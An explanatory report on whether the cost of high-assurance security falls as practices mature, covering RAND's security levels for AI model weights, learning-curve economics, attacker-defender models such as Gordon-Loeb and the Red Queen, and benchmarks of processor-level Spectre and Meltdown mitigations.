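# Whether the Overhead of High-Assurance Security Falls as Practices Mature

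## What high-assurance security costs, and what it would mean for the cost to fall

High-assurance security is protection designed to withstand highly capable attackers, such as state intelligence services, and backed by strong evidence that it works. Governments require it for classified information, and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now debate whether they need it too. Its overhead, meaning the money, labour, computing power or delay it adds to a piece of work, is high.

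Security practitioners disagree about whether this overhead will fall. One camp expects it to fall with practice, as the cost of many manufactured goods does (economists call this pattern a learning curve). With practice, security teams reuse designs, automate their tests and write requirements down once instead of negotiating them for every project. *Opportunity Cost and Missed Chances in Optimizing Cybersecurity*, an article in Communications of the ACM, gives a small example from the communications company Twilio. Two security architects there built an automated testing tool that saved $200,000 in its first year, when only one team used it, and other teams later used it for their own product releases. The figure does not show whether Twilio's network became harder or easier to attack.

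The other camp expects better attackers to keep pushing the cost up. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) bases this case on early tests of Anthropic's AI model Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute gave each simulated attack a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), worth about $12,500, and saw no sign of diminishing returns. If that pattern holds, the essay argues, a defender must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Cheaper computation doesn't help the defender, because the attacker can buy it too.

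This argument assumes that finding flaws depends on spending. Some flaws arise only when two harmless-looking mistakes combine, and a weak model can miss them however long it runs, so early access to a better model may matter more than a larger budget. The timing of that access could favour attackers or defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary.

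### Levels of security and classes of attacker

Any claim about the cost of security must specify which attackers the security should stop. AI companies and their critics mostly use a scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale concerns the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. Its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5).

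| Level | Attacker class | Attacks that the level should usually stop |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers, with moderate effort |
| SL3 | OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, the top of which can run more than 100 a year |
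| SL5 | OC5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

High assurance, in these terms, begins at about SL4. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) compare an OC5 operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Effort rises steeply along RAND's security scale. Its list of measures includes two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4, RAND expects much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than at lower levels, and it no longer trusts software alone at the most critical points. At SL5, the model weights sit on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving users. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable with the technology then available. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the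 scale from weights to research ideas and finds a similar rise in effort. The two lowest levels add a minimal burden, while the two highest would probably reshape how an organisation works.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about the measures that seemed likely to reduce productivity and collaboration the most. High-assurance security for AI therefore has no agreed baseline overhead against which to measure a decline.

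### What counts as overhead

Money spent on guards, shielded rooms and special hardware is the easiest overhead to see. Labour includes the security team's hours and the hours it takes from everyone else, as when programmers must sort through an automatic scanner's findings. Encryption, monitoring and isolation use computing power, so a protected machine does less useful work per second. Delay covers the weeks a finished product waits for review. These overheads often fall on different people. *Opportunity Cost and Missed Chances in Optimizing Cybersecurity* points out that a testing tool can be a good investment for the security team and still slow another team's software releases. A study of the security budget alone would miss that delay and count the tool as a success.

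An organisation pays once to build a shielded room or design a secure chip (until it needs a new one), but it pays for guards, staff vetting and outside testers year after year. When more systems share a one-time or fixed cost, the average cost per system falls even if no one has learned to do the work more efficiently.

An invented organisation runs a monitoring centre for $4 million a year and spends a further $600,000 a year on each system it protects. With 10 systems, it spends $10 million on security, which is $1 million per system and 10 per cent of its $100 million budget. Some years later it protects 30 systems and its budget has grown to $220 million. Security now costs $22 million. The total has more than doubled, the cost per system has fallen by about 27 per cent to $733,000, and the share of the budget is still 10 per cent. Whether security has become more or less expensive therefore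 depends on the measure. The cost per system fell only because more systems share the cost of the monitoring centre. The organisation has not become any better at security, since protecting one more system still costs $600,000 a year.

### Constant control and constant protection

Even a real fall in the cost of each system may be misleading, because attackers also improve. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a fixed set of measures, and capable attackers have a 5 per cent chance of getting through in any year. Three years later, the same measures cost $600,000 a year, but the attackers have improved and their chance has risen to 15 per cent. To bring it back to 5 per cent, the company must buy further measures for $700,000, which raises its annual bill to $1.3 million.

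Constant-control cost, the cost of running a fixed set of security measures whatever attackers can do, fell by 40 per cent in this example. Constant-protection cost, the cost of keeping the chance of a successful attack fixed as attackers improve, rose by 30 per cent. Much of the dispute between the two camps arises because one is talking about constant-control cost and the other about constant-protection cost.

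RAND defines its security levels by the protection they provide. A system is at SL5 if it could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, so reaching SL5 requires more as those states improve. For each level, RAND also gives a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that it expects to need correction over time. If a company implements the 2024 list and never revises it, its controls stay constant but its protection weakens as attackers improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's safety framework, which explicitly ties its commitments to RAND's goals and principles rather than to the concrete measures.

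Constant-control cost is much easier to observe than constant-protection cost, because an accountant can read it off invoices and timesheets. Constant-protection cost requires an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, and there is little public information about the best attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

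The cost of constant protection also depends on whether the risk is held constant per attempt or per year. RAND's experts scored the chance that a single operation succeeds. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, 10 attempts in a year give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give about 63 per cent. Cheaper and more frequent attacks can therefore raise the amount a defender must spend to keep the yearly risk constant, even if the attacker becomes no more skilful. State attackers already have some advantage here because they develop tools and access once and reuse them across many targets. As RAND notes, a further attack therefore costs them far less than building the capability.

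Overhead can also fall because assessors check less. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study of how the US government approves software, describes assessors who rarely combine technical depth, knowledge of the mission and mastery of the rules, and so produce "compliance theater rather than real security". An agency could drop some of that work and lose little protection. But the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended skipping compliance work before approval altogether. Carroll rejects the idea because no financial penalty can undo a leak of sensitive data from a system that nobody assessed. Both reforms would appear in the administrative record as fewer hours per approval, so telling them apart would require a separate measure, such as the number of serious flaws that testers find afterwards.

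### Accreditation, zero trust, enclaves and proof

Accreditation is an official's formal decision that a system is secure enough to operate. In the US government, this decision is called an Authorization to Operate (ATO), and agencies reach it through a step-by-step procedure called the Risk Management Framework. The official judges people, processes and technology together for a particular mission, so the same software needs a new ATO when different people use it for a different purpose. Carroll reports that contractors often misunderstand this. The usual remedy for the duplication is reciprocity, in which one organisation accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. The overhead of accreditation is largely paperwork and delay, and delay can itself cause harm when the software awaiting approval contains urgent fixes.

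Zero trust is a design in which the system checks each request instead of trusting users or devices because of where they are on the network. Older designs protected the network's perimeter but let anyone inside move freely, so a single stolen password could give an attacker access to a great deal. Two organisations that both report having adopted zero trust may have done very different amounts of work, because it can be adopted to different degrees. RAND uses a maturity scale from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and calls for the "Traditional" stage at SL1, "Initial" at SL2, "Advanced" at SL3 and "Optimal" at SL4.

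The word "enclave" has two meanings. A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area that the processor protects so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Running programs inside such areas is called confidential computing, and its recurring overhead is mainly extra computing power. RAND includes confidential computing at SL4 "when available", and in mid-2024 considered it promising but not ready for production. It may also be inadequate against the best attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware to protect weights in national security settings where a trusted execution environment is not enough. A compliance enclave is a separate, tightly controlled computing environment where a contractor keeps sensitive government data so that the rules don't apply to the rest of its network. This saves the contractor money,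 but doesn't necessarily mean it has become any better at security.

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. The proof covers every input that the specification allows, not just those that somebody tried in testing. Engineers can also apply the method to chips, and RAND asks for it at SL5 for key hardware components. Most of the work comes before release, although engineers may have to repair the proof if the program later changes. Formal verification is unusual in the dispute over costs because a correct proof does not weaken as attackers become more skilful, so long as its assumptions hold. Attackers can still get around those assumptions, for example by bribing an administrator.

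### Why AI companies need an answer

A thief who obtains the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can run it without the developer's safeguards, for a tiny fraction of the training cost. Current defences fall well short of high assurance. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of December 2026 that puts both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, the company had described state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws as outside the scope of its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer meets the bar of defending against them.

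These companies can adopt defence-grade security now or later, and the better choice depends on how its cost changes over time. If constant-protection cost falls as the whole industry gains experience, a company that waits will pay less because others will have made the expensive mistakes. If it falls only with a company's own experience, waiting saves nothing and leaves the weights exposed in the meantime. If it rises, a company that waits will pay more and have further to catch up. A fall in constant-control cost doesn't settle the choice, because a company that fears theft by a foreign state has little use for cheaper measures that the state can already defeat.

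Lead times complicate the choice, because secure buildings and chips take years to produce at any price and a company cannot get them quickly in an emergency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may one day need the top levels to plan the slow items now, even if full implementation is years away. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* similarly aims to let American AI companies implement SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants the US government to help create that option through a national programme. All of these plans start the slow parts early and postpone much of the recurring overhead. This is attractive if that overhead is going to fall, but riskier if attackers improve faster than defenders can prepare.

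A company that accepts heavy security overhead alone may also fall behind rivals that do not. Partly because of the "costs to innovation", the developer's framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* limits its recommendation to SL2 for one class of models useful in cyberattacks. It recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility rather than leave the decision to them.

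## Theory: learning curves against an opponent who also learns

The hope that security will become cheaper with practice rests on a pattern that engineers first documented in aircraft factories. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published "Factors affecting the Cost of Airplanes", which related the cost of an aircraft to the number the factory had already built. Economists now call the relation Wright's law:

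C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b is a positive number that sets how fast cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so cost falls by a fixed percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. When b is about 0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent. If the first aircraft then takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000.

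*Profit from the learning curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) reports that aircraft makers found a rate of about 20 per cent so regularly, for fighters, bombers and transports alike, that people began to look for a general theory. Savings depend on doublings of experience, however, so they slow down unless output keeps growing. A workshop that builds ten units a year doubles its experience in its second year, but needs two more years to double it again, and then another four. Organisations build few facilities that could resist a top-priority state operation, so a decade of such work may contain only a handful of doublings.

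### Why practice lowers cost, and when it does not

Wright attributed the fall to workers who grew familiar with the manufacturing process, wasted less material and acquired better tools. Later writers also credited economies of scale and standard parts, which let a factory reuse work. People improve with practice more than machines do. Hirschmann reports that hand assembly makes up three-quarters of the direct labour in building an airframe, and that costs fall more slowly where machines set the pace. Security involves both kinds of work. Auditors will probably review networks faster as they gain experience, but a processor doesn't get faster at encrypting files with practice.

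*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. His law therefore applies to constant-control cost. It gives no reason to expect constant-protection cost to fall, because a defender facing better attackers has to keep changing the design.

Even organisations making the same product differ widely in how fast they learn, and some hardly learn at all. Argote and Epple (1990), in *Learning Curves in Manufacturing*, trace the differences to staff turnover, economies of scale, knowledge borrowed from other products and organisations, and "forgetting", the loss of know-how. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found strong support for forgetting in the records of a commercial aircraft maker. The firm's experience lost value over time, and only part of it carried over from one aircraft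 model to another, so unit cost did not simply fall as total output grew.

The evidence on forgetting is mixed. *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007) used original archive records to re-examine American wartime shipyards, the best-known case. It found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had reported, possibly zero. But those shipyards launched hundreds of near-identical ships in four years, so they had far less time to forget than an organisation that builds one secure facility every ten years with a different contractor each time.

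Secrecy also slows the spread of lessons between organisations. In a 2015 ITPro news report, *Why cyber security will cost 40% more in 10 years' time*, Trey Ford of the security company Rapid7 complained that confidentiality agreements and worries about shareholders kept security chiefs from sharing details of breaches. If each company learns only from its own mistakes, the industry will move down the learning curve more slowly than its total experience suggests.

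The wartime shipyards also show how a study can mistake lower quality for learning. Between 1941 and 1945, American yards built more than 2,500 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one standard design. At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, labour fell from 1.73 million hours for the first ship to 475,000 for the last. Across the programme, each doubling of output cut labour per ship by 12 to 24 per cent, and economists came to treat the case as unusually clean evidence of learning by doing. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went back to the archives and found that some of the apparent learning was a decline in quality.

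Calship started work in a half-built yard and kept adding cranes and welding equipment, so its workers had far more machinery by the end. The ships also changed, because incentive payments for fast work encouraged bad welding. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous, and ships built in fewer hours were more likely to crack. After Thompson accounted for the machinery, the quality of the ships, the technology and how fully the yard was used, learning explained almost none of the gain.

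People eventually notice a cracked hull, but they may never notice that security checks were hasty, especially if the attackers who benefit are spies who want to stay hidden.

### How well learning curves predict

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws of technological progress on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past date, they fitted each law to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with what followed. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output, was nearly as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

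The near-tie arose because output grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies. If cost falls over time as e^(−mt) and cumulative output grows as e^(gt), eliminating t makes cost proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law with b = m/g. The data could therefore hardly separate learning from the passage of time.

The difference matters to a company thinking of waiting. Under Moore's law, cost falls with time alone. Under Wright's law, it falls only if somebody does the work, so it won't fall if every company waits. Nagy and colleagues also found that a law based purely on economies of scale forecast costs only somewhat worse than Wright's, so scale may explain much of the fall.

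The forecasts are useful but imprecise. The study's expected cost for household solar power in 2030 was 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. A security planner who relied on a similar curve might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

Nagy and colleagues also included a technology only if its basic unit stayed the same throughout a record of at least ten years. Launching satellites meets that condition because gravity does not change as rockets improve. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that launch costs follow Wright's law almost perfectly, and projects a fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040. In high-assurance security, the unit is one system protected against the best attackers, and the work it requires changes whenever the attackers do.

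### Rising costs in French nuclear power

Nuclear power is a case in which costs rose as builders gained experience. Many economists attribute the increase in the United States to larger and more complex reactors, which took longer to build and needed closer monitoring by regulators. Experience may have contributed by encouraging manufacturers to attempt harder designs. American utilities also built such varied plants that lessons from one were difficult to apply to the next.

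France avoided many of these problems. It made decisions centrally, standardised its reactors, kept its regulations stable and built quickly. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, reconstructed the programme's costs from little-known public records and found that construction costs still rose substantially, even after adjusting for inflation. He called it a case of "negative learning by doing".

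In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012), Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used construction costs that France's Court of Auditors had published that year, and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the cost escalation. The move to larger reactors still raised costs, but among reactors of the same size and type, costs fell with experience.

The later study is more reliable because it uses the auditors' figures, and its finding makes "negative learning" a misleading name. French builders did learn to build each model more cheaply, but then moved on to a more demanding one. France is a poor test of how tightening safety rules affects costs because its regulation was stable, but the larger designs raised costs in a similar way. The same could happen in security if engineers learned to run each generation of controls more cheaply while attackers kept forcing them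 to adopt a more demanding one.

### How fast requirements must grow to cancel learning

Learning lowers the total cost of security only if it outpaces growth in the number of controls needed. Suppose the unit cost of a control falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience, and experience doubles every two years. Unit cost then falls by about 10.6 per cent a year, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.894. Suppose also that attackers improve, so that keeping the same protection takes 15 per cent more controls every year. Total cost then changes by a factor of 1.15 × 0.894, or about 1.029, which is a rise of about 2.9 per cent a year.

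After ten years, each control costs a third of what it did, but the organisation needs four times as many, so a security bill of $10 million has grown to $13.3 million. To break even, with the bill staying at $10 million, the number of controls would have to grow by about 11.8 per cent a year (1 ÷ 0.894), which exactly offsets the fall in unit cost.

| Annual growth in required controls | Annual change in total cost | Change over ten years |
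|---|---|---|
| 5% | −6.1% | −47% |
| 11.8% | None | None |
| 15% | +2.9% | +33% |
| 25% | +11.8% | +205% |

The outcome is sensitive to the growth in controls, which nobody knows well. If that growth is 25 per cent rather than 5, with the learning rate unchanged, the bill triples instead of halving.

A fast-growing company could miss the rise altogether. If the organisation with the $10 million bill has a total budget of $200 million, it spends 5 per cent on security. If the budget grows by 20 per cent a year, it reaches about $1.24 billion after ten years, and the $13.3 million bill is only 1.1 per cent of it. The security share has fallen by nearly four-fifths even though the same level of protection costs more. With a flat budget, the share would have risen to 6.6 per cent.

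The example favours the defender by assuming that experience doubles every two years. That is growth of about 41 per cent a year, much faster than the growth in controls, so most of the experience has to come from elsewhere, such as other companies or a growing security industry. If the organisation learns only from its own work, and its experience grows at the same 15 per cent a year as its controls, unit cost falls by only 4.4 per cent a year. Total cost then rises by 9.9 per cent a year and is about 2.6 times as large after ten years.

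If the defender's experience grows only as fast as the number of controls, total cost is proportional to the number of controls raised to the power 1 − b. This cost rises at any learning rate below 50 per cent, however slowly the requirements grow. The defender can break even only by drawing on outside experience. Shared designs and lessons may therefore matter more to the cost of high-assurance security than how quickly any single company learns.

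### Adding an opponent who learns

So far the attackers have improved at a constant rate, whatever the defender does. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Neil Johnson and colleagues, 2011) models a contest in which both sides adapt. The title refers to the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. In the model, the Red Queen is a small attacker, such as an insurgent group, and her opponent, the Blue King, is a large state.

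The model predicts the time between attacks:

τ(n) = τ(1) × n^(−b)

τ(1) is the interval between the first attack and the second, and τ(n) is the interval after the nth. The formula has the same shape as Wright's law, with the time between attacks in place of the cost per unit, so it amounts to a learning curve for the attacker. Here b depends on how both sides adapt. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) explains that when b is zero, the two are evenly matched and attacks keep coming at the same rate. When b is positive, they come faster and faster.

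In the model from *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), the time between attacks is inversely proportional to the Red Queen's advantage, which moves up or down by a fixed step after each attack, with equal probability. If the steps are independent, the advantage follows a random walk. Its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so b is 0.5. If one gain makes the next more likely, b can rise as high as 1. If each gain provokes a response that cancels it, b stays near zero.

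With b at 0.5 and a first interval of 30 days, the interval between attacks falls to 3 days by the hundredth attack. To keep the number of successful attacks a year constant, the defender must by then have cut each attack's chance of success to a tenth of its original level. The hundredth attack arrives about a year and a half after the first, but the rate takes nearly 15 more years to rise tenfold again, at the 10,000th attack. The burden on the defender therefore grows very fast at first and then more slowly, unlike the steady 15 per cent a year in the worked example, so it could outpace the defender's learning in the early years and fall behind it later.

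Johnson and colleagues make strong assumptions. They reduce each side's skill, equipment and morale to one number, their relative advantage, and tie the frequency of attacks directly to it. A random walk with equal odds is as likely to favour the state as the insurgents, so the formula predicts the likely size of the lead but not who will hold it. The data concern fatal attacks by insurgents, whereas a spy agency that wants one set of model weights may prefer a single well-prepared operation to many quick ones.

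More frequent attacks don't prove that the attacker has learned anything, either. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* also describes a rival model by Aaron Clauset, in which each attack helps a group recruit and a larger group attacks more often. Attacks accelerate in the same way in this model, even though the group's skill doesn't improve. This makes it hard to separate an attacker's learning from its growth, just as Nagy and colleagues had difficulty separating learning from scale.

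The Red Queen model does not include money. A defender who keeps pace with an improving attacker would see a constant rate of attacks, whether the yearly spending needed to keep pace was rising or falling.

### How much security is worth buying

The Gordon-Loeb model, which the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, deals directly with money. It starts from the probability p that an attack occurs, the probability v that the attack succeeds if the organisation spends nothing extra, and the loss ℓ if it does. The expected loss is v × p × ℓ. Extra spending of z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and the organisation chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

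[v − S(z, v)] × p × ℓ − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum makes a vulnerable system perfectly safe. For two broad families of breach-probability functions, they showed that the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/e, about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. As *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes, this amount covers only spending beyond an existing baseline, so the ceiling does not apply to a whole security budget.

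The 37 per cent rule does not always hold. *SECAdvisor* (2023) describes a counterexample, followed by a proof that the rule holds whenever the logarithm of S is convex in spending, a stricter condition than diminishing returns alone. It also reports another finding by Gordon and Loeb, that the best investment does not always rise with vulnerability, because some systems are so exposed that protecting them costs more than it saves.

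That result matters for anyone who uses security budgets to measure cost. Suppose an organisation faces one attack a year, with a 50 per cent chance of success and a loss of $20 million if it succeeds, so its expected loss is $10 million. Let S be v ÷ (αz + 1), one of Gordon and Loeb's forms, where z is in millions of dollars and α measures how much protection the money buys. Now suppose attackers improve so that α halves, and then halves again.

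| Value of α | Most profitable spending | Resulting chance of breach | Spending needed to keep the chance at 15.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.16 million | 15.8% | $2.16 million |
| 0.5 | $2.47 million | 22.4% | $4.32 million |
| 0.25 | $2.32 million | 31.6% | $8.65 million |

The organisation's spending barely changes, and dips at the end, while its chance of a breach doubles. Maintaining the original level of protection would now cost four times as much, but this increase doesn't appear in the accounts because the organisation rationally chose not to pay it. A security budget can therefore stay stable while the cost of maintaining the same level of protection rises steeply.

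The organisation in Gordon and Loeb's model also counts only its own losses. *SECAdvisor* lists harm to outsiders among the original model's omissions. If thieves used stolen model weights to attack other people, the developer would bear only part of the damage, and a budget that was optimal for the developer would be too small once other people's losses were counted.

The largest omission in Gordon and Loeb's model is an attacker who reacts to the defence. The model covers a single period and treats p, v and ℓ as constants. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. The Gordon-Loeb level of spending is then too low across broad ranges of initial vulnerability, and a rational defender may spend as much as the entire potential loss. The best policy can also jump from heavy spending to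 none as vulnerability changes.

Technology could also help the defender. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) extends the model over several periods and lets the chance of a breach change suddenly when a new technology arrives. In this version, the best level of spending can fall. The result is theoretical, since the paper does not identify a technology that has had this effect, but it shows that costs need not rise against an adaptive opponent.

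### RAND's ten-year projection

Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015), in *The Defender's Dilemma*, tried to put many of these forces into one model. RAND published the study, and Juniper Networks, which sells network and security equipment, sponsored it. The researchers interviewed 18 chief information security officers, who generally thought that attackers had the advantage and would keep it. They then simulated the years 2015 to 2025 for 1,024 organisations that differed in size, how much they stood to lose and how well they used security tools.

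In the model, an organisation's expected loss is the value at risk, multiplied by the chance that an attacker gets in and the chance that the intruder then does serious harm. Each year the organisation considers four remedies in a fixed order: training its staff, buying security tools, restricting phones and other smart devices, and cutting parts of its network off from the internet. It adds more of each until the next step would cost more than it saves.

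The number of computers grows by 10 per cent a year, the number of smart devices by 25 per cent, and the loss from a successful attack by 5 per cent. But better software cuts the chance of penetrating a given computer by 15 per cent a year and a given device by 10 per cent. Two new tools come on the market every year. Half of all tools lose effectiveness as they become popular, because attackers develop countermeasures.

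Libicki and colleagues reported that the total cost of losses and protection rose by 38 per cent over the decade, though their breakdown by size of organisation adds up to a rise of 35 per cent.

| Cost (losses in 2015 = 100) | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from attacks | 100.0 | 109.6 |
| Training | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Security tools | 6.9 | 23.1 |
| Restrictions on devices | 1.4 | 16.7 |
| Isolated networks | 18.8 | 19.6 |
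| Total | 130.5 | 176.4 |

Losses rose by only a tenth, while the cost of protection more than doubled. Tools and restrictions on devices account for about two-thirds of the total increase. The burden of the restrictions is more inconvenience than spending, so most of their share of the increase would never appear in a security budget.

The projection gives little support to the idea that attackers drive costs up by learning. Attackers in the model make no decisions. Changing their countermeasures from weak to strong altered losses by no more than 2 per cent by the tenth year, because organisations switched to tools that attackers could not easily counter. Costs rose mainly because organisations had more devices to defend and more to lose. Software quality mattered much more than countermeasures. The cost of attacks in the tenth year differed by a factor of more than three between doubling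 and halving the rate at which computer software improved.

Defenders don't learn in the model either. The price of a tool depends on the buyer's size but never falls over time, so there is no learning curve for rising requirements to cancel. Each organisation minimises its total cost, as in the Gordon-Loeb model, instead of holding its risk constant. Libicki and colleagues acknowledge that this approach suits defence against ordinary criminals, who give up when an attack stops paying, but they write that a system has to be close to impenetrable against a determined state intelligence service. Their 38 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate how the cost of high-assurance security will change.

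The study's observations about countermeasures apply more widely. Attackers can buy most commercial security products and test their methods against them, so defenders who rely on recognising an attacker's habits must keep updating their tools. Training, careful control of access, good records of what is on the network, and isolation are much harder to counter, so experience with them should stay useful for longer.

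Some software improvements have ended a whole class of attack. From 2001, self-copying programs called worms spread across the internet, each generation faster than the last. They stopped after about three years, when Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that fixed many of the underlying weaknesses. Libicki and colleagues argue that defenders would eventually gain the advantage everywhere if networks and software stopped changing, but the industry keeps introducing new products with new flaws.

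The authors warned readers not to treat their forecasts as predictions, because the data needed to check the model did not exist. ITPro nonetheless rounded the 38 per cent up to 40 and reported some of the model's output as what RAND had "predicted". The total still cannot be checked, because it includes undetected thefts and the inconvenience of restrictions. Spending on security products and services is easier to track. The research firm Gartner (2015) put it at $75.4 billion worldwide for 2015, and Gartner (2025) forecast $213 billion for 2025, a 2.8-fold increase, or about 11 per cent a year.

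The closest items in the model, tools and training, rose about threefold. The match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Gartner's figures include inflation and the growth of the world economy, while the model has a fixed number of organisations. *The Defender's Dilemma* also cited an existing trend of 10 to 15 per cent growth a year, and extending that trend would have given much the same result.

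Gartner's figures are consistent with individual controls getting cheaper while total spending grows. In 2015 the firm lowered its forecast because mature security products were becoming commodities. Ten years later, security software was the fastest-growing part of the market, largely because companies had moved their systems to the cloud and needed new kinds of protection there. The figures don't measure whether buyers were better protected by the end of the decade.

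## Controlled measurements: the slowdown from processor-level protection

A paired benchmark isolates the overhead of security better than spending totals do, because those totals also reflect inflation, growth and changes in what companies do. An engineer runs the same program on the same machine, once with a protection switched on and once with it off, and the difference in speed is the protection's overhead. Repeating the test on each new generation of processors shows how the overhead changes as the technology matures.

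The method measures only computing power, so it leaves out the staff who configure the protection and the price of a new processor. It keeps the work constant, but the protection can vary because a setting with the same name may switch on a weaker defence in a later product.

### Defences against Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by working ahead. When a program reaches a decision that depends on data still on its way from memory, the processor predicts the outcome and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of that work remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. In late 2017 researchers discovered that attackers could use these traces to read secrets.

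In one form of Spectre, the attacker targets a program that checks whether a requested position lies inside a list before reading the entry there. The attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor comes to predict another valid one, and then asks for a position outside the list. Before finishing the check, the processor reads data that the attacker has no right to see. It then discards the result, but the attacker can work out what the data was by timing how quickly different pieces of memory load afterwards. Meltdown, a related flaw, let an ordinary program read memory that belonged to the operating system. Developers of operating systems and browsers responded with software defences, which slowed computers down.

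*Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022) measured this slowdown on five Intel and three AMD processors, with designs dating from 2014 to 2021. Behrens's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022), describes the work in detail. The researchers ran Linux on each machine with its default defences, then switched the defences off in turn to measure how much each one slowed the machine. Results varied by a couple of per cent from run to run, so they repeated each test until the statistical error was small. They compared each machine mainly with itself, because the processors also differed in speed, memory and number of cores.

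The slowdown from protecting the operating system fell from more than 30 per cent on older Intel processors to less than 3 per cent on the latest ones, as measured by LEBench, a set of tests that repeatedly call on the operating system. On Octane 2, a test of JavaScript (the language that makes web pages interactive) in the Firefox browser, the slowdown stayed at 15 to 25 per cent. Programs that mostly calculate, and so rarely cross a security boundary, ran at almost the same speed with or without the default defences.

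LEBench results improved because Intel fixed some of the flaws in its hardware. To keep Meltdown attacks from reading the operating system's memory, Linux on older chips had to switch to a different memory map whenever a program called the operating system, then switch back. Each switch took about 200 processor cycles, compared with 40 to 50 for the instruction that makes the call. Linux also had to clear some of the processor's internal buffers before returning to the program, because another family of flaws could leak their contents. A third defence clears the processor's record of past predictions when Linux switches programs, so that one program cannot use Spectre against the next.

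| Intel processor | Switching memory maps (cycles) | Clearing buffers (cycles) | Clearing predictions (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadwell (2014) | 206 | 610 | 5,573 |
| Skylake Client (2015) | 191 | 518 | 4,537 |
| Cascade Lake (2019) | 0 | 458 | 340 |
| Ice Lake Client (2019) | 0 | 0 | 2,455 |
| Ice Lake Server (2021) | 0 | 0 | 836 |

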